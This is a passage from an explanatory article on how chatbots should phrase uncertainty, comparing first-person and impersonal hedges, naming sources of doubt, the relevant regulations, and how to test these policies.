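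Google and Microsoft have published related advice for product designers. Google's *People + AI Guidebook* discusses when and how to display a model's confidence, and Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* recommend making clear how well a system can do its job. Neither sets rules for a particular chatbot, and both are mainly about what to show users rather than which pronoun to use.

### What the law requires

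No law in force appears to regulate whether a chatbot uses "I" when expressing uncertainty. The closest laws are meant to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine.

China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services are the most likely place to find a rule about chatbots using "I". The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 included duties to remind users that they are interacting with an AI and to guard against emotional dependence. A provider could meet both duties with an on-screen notice and still let the chatbot use "I" in every answer. The European Union's AI Act also requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

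The AI Act also addresses overreliance. Kim and colleagues cite Article 14 of the draft Act, which they read as requiring companies to develop and evaluate ways to prevent overreliance. In the final Act, the article covers only systems classed as high-risk, and it requires that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output. Makers of high-risk systems will also have to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. This is close to a track-record statement, but it will appear in a manual instead of next to the answer. These duties don't apply yet.

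Kim and colleagues advise regulators against blanket requirements on uncertainty wording until there is more research. They also warn that someone spreading misinformation could add hedges to make it more persuasive. A law requiring a hedge on every answer could make this easier, because readers would no longer learn anything from seeing one.

### Should chatbots use "I" at all?

Much of the debate about "I" concerns responsibility, and both sides appeal to it. Critics in the tradition of Shneiderman, the computer scientist who advised against "I" in 1993, want users to see software as a tool for which people are responsible. A chatbot that outputs "I'm sorry, I got the date wrong" seems to take the blame, although it can't pay compensation or be disciplined.

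In the 2024 case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's website chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. In that case, at least, the company was responsible regardless of how its chatbot referred to itself.

Defenders of "I" can reply that impersonal wording hides responsibility even more. "It's unclear when the bridge opened" doesn't identify who is unsure, much as "mistakes were made" doesn't identify who made them. The first person also separates a system's own guess from its sources. "The town's website gives 1881, but I think it was 1874" shows the reader that the chatbot is contradicting the website. With "it was probably 1874" instead, the correction could come from another source.

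These arguments are about different kinds of responsibility. The word "I" can show which system produced a claim, but not which company is accountable for it. A developer can show both by naming the product and its maker on the screen.

The other main argument for "I" is that it makes conversation natural. When a user asks a chatbot "How sure are you?", "Not very, I'm guessing" is a more ordinary reply than "The level of certainty is low", which sounds like a form letter. An assistant that never used "I" would also need another way to describe its own actions, such as opening a file or failing to load a web page. "This system" works but becomes tiring in a long conversation.

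However, Kim and colleagues list possible harms from treating AI systems as human, including excessive trust, deception, weaker human control and the spread of stereotypes. Experiments so far don't show that "I" alone makes a system seem noticeably more human. But most measured reactions within one session, and these harms could develop over months of use. Kim and colleagues call for research on the long-term effects.

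The argument from natural conversation is the stronger of the two for casual exchanges, because every awkward sentence makes the exchange worse, while the harm from "I" is unproven. It is weaker for a search engine or a medical reference tool, because people who look up a dosage may not expect a conversation.

### Four policies and three questions

A developer who has decided whether to allow "I" still needs a policy for wording uncertainty. The developer can choose first-person wording throughout, impersonal wording throughout, or the first person for doubt and impersonal wording for confidence. A fourth option is to give the reason for the doubt, for example that sources disagree, that a search found nothing, or how often similar answers have been right.

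The table applies these policies to three questions. The first is the date of the bridge, which is in the town archive but not in the system's data. The second is when people first reached the Americas, for which archaeologists' estimates range from about 16,000 to more than 20,000 years ago. The third is whether it will rain tomorrow, which a weather service has given an 80% chance.

| Policy | Bridge date | First people in the Americas | Tomorrow's rain |
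|---|---|---|---|
| First-person throughout | "I'm not sure, but 1874" | "I'm not sure when they arrived" | "I'm 80% sure it will rain" |
| Impersonal throughout | "It's unclear, but 1874" | "It's unclear when they arrived" | "There is an 80% chance of rain" |
| Mixed | "I'm not sure, but 1874" | "I'm not sure when they arrived" | "There is an 80% chance of rain" |
| Naming the source of doubt | "A search found no source for the date, so 1874 is a guess" | "Archaeologists disagree about when they arrived" | "The weather service gives an 80% chance of rain" |

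Each policy also needs different data and tends to fail in a different way.

| Policy | Data it needs | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|
| First-person throughout | A calibrated estimate of how reliable the system's answer is | Readers think that a better source would settle an open question |
| Impersonal throughout | Evidence of what people outside the system know | Readers mistake a gap in the system's data for a gap in human knowledge |
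| Mixed | A calibrated estimate and a cut-off between doubt and confidence | Overconfident answers sound like established facts |
| Naming the source of doubt | Records of searches, sources or past results | The stated reason is wrong |

**First-person throughout** suits the bridge, because it is the system that lacks the date. It works worst for the Americas, because a student who reads "I'm not sure when they arrived" may look for the correct date and copy the first figure that another website states without a hedge. For the rain, "I'm 80% sure" presents the weather service's forecast as the chatbot's own judgement. If the forecast is outdated, the reader doesn't know where to look for a newer one.

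This policy also covers confident answers, such as "I'm certain it was 1874", which Kim and colleagues warn against.

**Impersonal throughout** reverses the pattern. "It's unclear when they arrived" is accurate for the Americas, and "There is an 80% chance of rain" is how people normally talk about the weather. (Readers can still misunderstand it, for example as rain for 80% of the day.) For the bridge, it wrongly suggests that nobody knows the date. To avoid this, the system would have to know whether anyone knows the date of each bridge users ask about, which is usually harder than knowing that it lacks the date itself.

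**The mixed policy** follows from Kim and colleagues' warning that first-person confidence may worsen overreliance, but the evidence for that warning is thin. They cite the trivia game by Zhou and colleagues, in which people relied on "I am certain" and "It is certain" almost equally often.

Removing "I" from confident answers could backfire, because impersonal forecasts sounded more like fact to participants in Fox and Ülkümen's study. If a system gets the bridge's date wrong, "It is certain that it was 1874" may do more harm than "I'm certain it was 1874". This has not yet been tested with AI answers.

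The mixed policy also needs a cut-off. If a developer sets it at 50%, a bridge date given a 49% chance of being correct would come with "I'm not sure", while one given 51% would come with "It was probably". The wording would switch from first person to impersonal, and the tone would change, because of a two-point difference that the system probably can't measure. Forecasts create another problem, because a 30% chance of rain is also a 70% chance of a dry day. The same forecast could produce "I'm not sure it will rain" or "It will probably stay dry", depending on how the user phrased the question.

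**Naming the source of doubt** is the only policy that gives a suitable answer to all three questions. It also shows readers what to do next, which is to contact the archive about the bridge, read both sides on the Americas, and check the forecast again in the morning. This fits how people already check answers. In a survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, Warren and colleagues found that looking up more information online and reviewing the AI's sources were among the most common ways of checking an answer, while asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common.

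A stated reason for doubt can be false even when the doubt is justified. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, one invented chatbot answer gave the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons. For the low-confidence version, the researchers added that there "may be disagreement in the math world" about the approach. There is no such disagreement, since the answer follows from Newton's second law, and the correct version of the answer (2 metres per second squared) carried the same warning. A plain "I'm not sure" would have been less misleading because it wouldn't have suggested that experts disagree.

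Chatbots can also invent sources. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed had followed links from a chatbot to websites that didn't exist. Others admitted they might not check a source if they were in a hurry. A sentence like "Three sources give 1874" could therefore increase trust even if nobody checks the sources. It could also be true but misleading if two of the three copied the date from the third.

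### What each reason requires

A developer can prevent many false reasons for uncertainty by allowing each one only when it is supported by a record that software keeps outside the model. "A search found no source" should appear only if the log shows a search with no relevant results. "The sources disagree" requires at least two independent sources with different answers. Even then, experts may not really be in dispute, since one source could be a respected journal and the other an anonymous blog. "The weather service gives 80%" requires a forecast for the right place and day.

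A track-record statement needs the most preparation. Suppose a developer wants to say that the system's answers about bridges have been right 30% of the time. With 100 checked answers, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level. To reduce it to 5 points, the developer needs about 320 checked answers, since 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 323. If the system is much better on famous bridges than on obscure ones, the developer needs a separate set of checked answers for each group. An update to the model could make these figures out of date.

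This makes track-record statements practical for narrow products that answer the same kinds of questions many times, such as a tool that reads dates from scanned documents. They are much less practical for a general chatbot, which gets questions on subjects as different as bridges, knitting and tax law. In the rain example, the weather service's record is a better guide than the chatbot's, because the chatbot only passes on the forecast.

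When none of these records exists, the system shouldn't make up a reason, and naming the system as the one in doubt is the most accurate fallback. A developer could therefore combine the policies in a fixed order:

1. If a reliable outside forecast or estimate exists, give it and name where it came from.
2. If independent, credible sources disagree, describe the disagreement.
3. If a search found nothing, state that and label the answer a guess.
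4. Otherwise, use "I'm not sure" or "This system isn't sure".

In the bridge example, a system following this order would write "A search found no source for the date, so 1874 is a guess" if it had searched, and "I'm not sure, but 1874" if it had not. At the last step, developers can decide whether the system should use "I".

The order is untested as a whole, and parts of it may matter less to users than to philosophers. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people rated whether they had enough information to judge an answer. Average ratings ranged only from 3.34 out of 5, for a confidence label in a chat bubble, to 3.50, for source icons with a sentence about the sources. These ratings don't show whether the sentence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

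A developer could find out by giving users questions of all three kinds, with some right and some wrong answers, and recording how often they accept the right ones and the wrong ones. Testing only the bridge question would favour first-person wording, and testing only the rain question would favour impersonal wording. The participants should also be people who will rely on the product. Kim and colleagues point out that a hedge that lowers trust may be undesirable where people already trust a system too little. For example, a wording that helps overconfident students could lead cautious nurses to ignore a tool that is usually right.
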